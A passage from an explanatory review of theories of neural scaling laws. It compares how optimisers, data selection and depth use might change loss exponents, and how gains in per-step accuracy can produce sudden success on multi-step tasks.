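The optimiser may also affect how much of its width a network uses. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) compares how the effective rank of a network's representations grows with scale under different optimisers. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions that carry most of the variation. For rare tokens, one version of this measure grew with an exponent of at most 0.70 under AdamW and at least 0.91 under Muon, across the learning rates tested. If interference depends on the number of dimensions in use, width alone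 is an incomplete measure of capacity, and the choice of optimiser could change the width exponent.

The accounts differ most on the effect of better data. Liu and Gore expect it to change the coefficients, because feature frequencies affect c_m and the shape of the next-token probabilities affects the coefficient for training time. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the exponent depends on the correlations in the data. They also cite a 2022 paper by Sorscher and colleagues in which selecting the training data gave better than power-law scaling. If that works for language models at scale, the exponents are not fixed.

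In their study of depth, Liu and colleagues suggest that architectures could use it better by encouraging layers to build on one another instead of averaging out their errors, perhaps by running the same layers repeatedly. Liu and Gore predict that such looped models will keep the same exponents if their layers still average. They predict the same for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters. They present no tests of either prediction. Mixture-of-experts models can also gain parameters without becoming wider or deeper, so the formula N ≈ 12m²ℓ and the optimum derived from it would need to change.

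Using depth much better would have a limited effect as long as the width term falls as 1/m. If the depth exponent rose from 1 to 3, the parameter exponent at the best shape would rise from 1/3 to 3/7. If depth caused no loss at all, the parameter exponent would be 1/2. With a data exponent of 1/3, the compute exponent would then be 1/5, and halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute instead of 64.

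### From loss to performance on tasks

All these predictions concern the loss in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the superposition paper, Liu and colleagues caution that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in reasoning, or in how much they improve with later reinforcement learning (training on rewards). They leave this question to future work.

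If a network stores skills separately, a larger one should gain rare skills that a smaller one lacks entirely. If features overlap, a larger network should make fewer errors with features that the smaller one already represents. Sudden success on a task would not be enough to tell these explanations apart, because gradual improvement on single steps can also produce it. Assuming errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task without error in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%.
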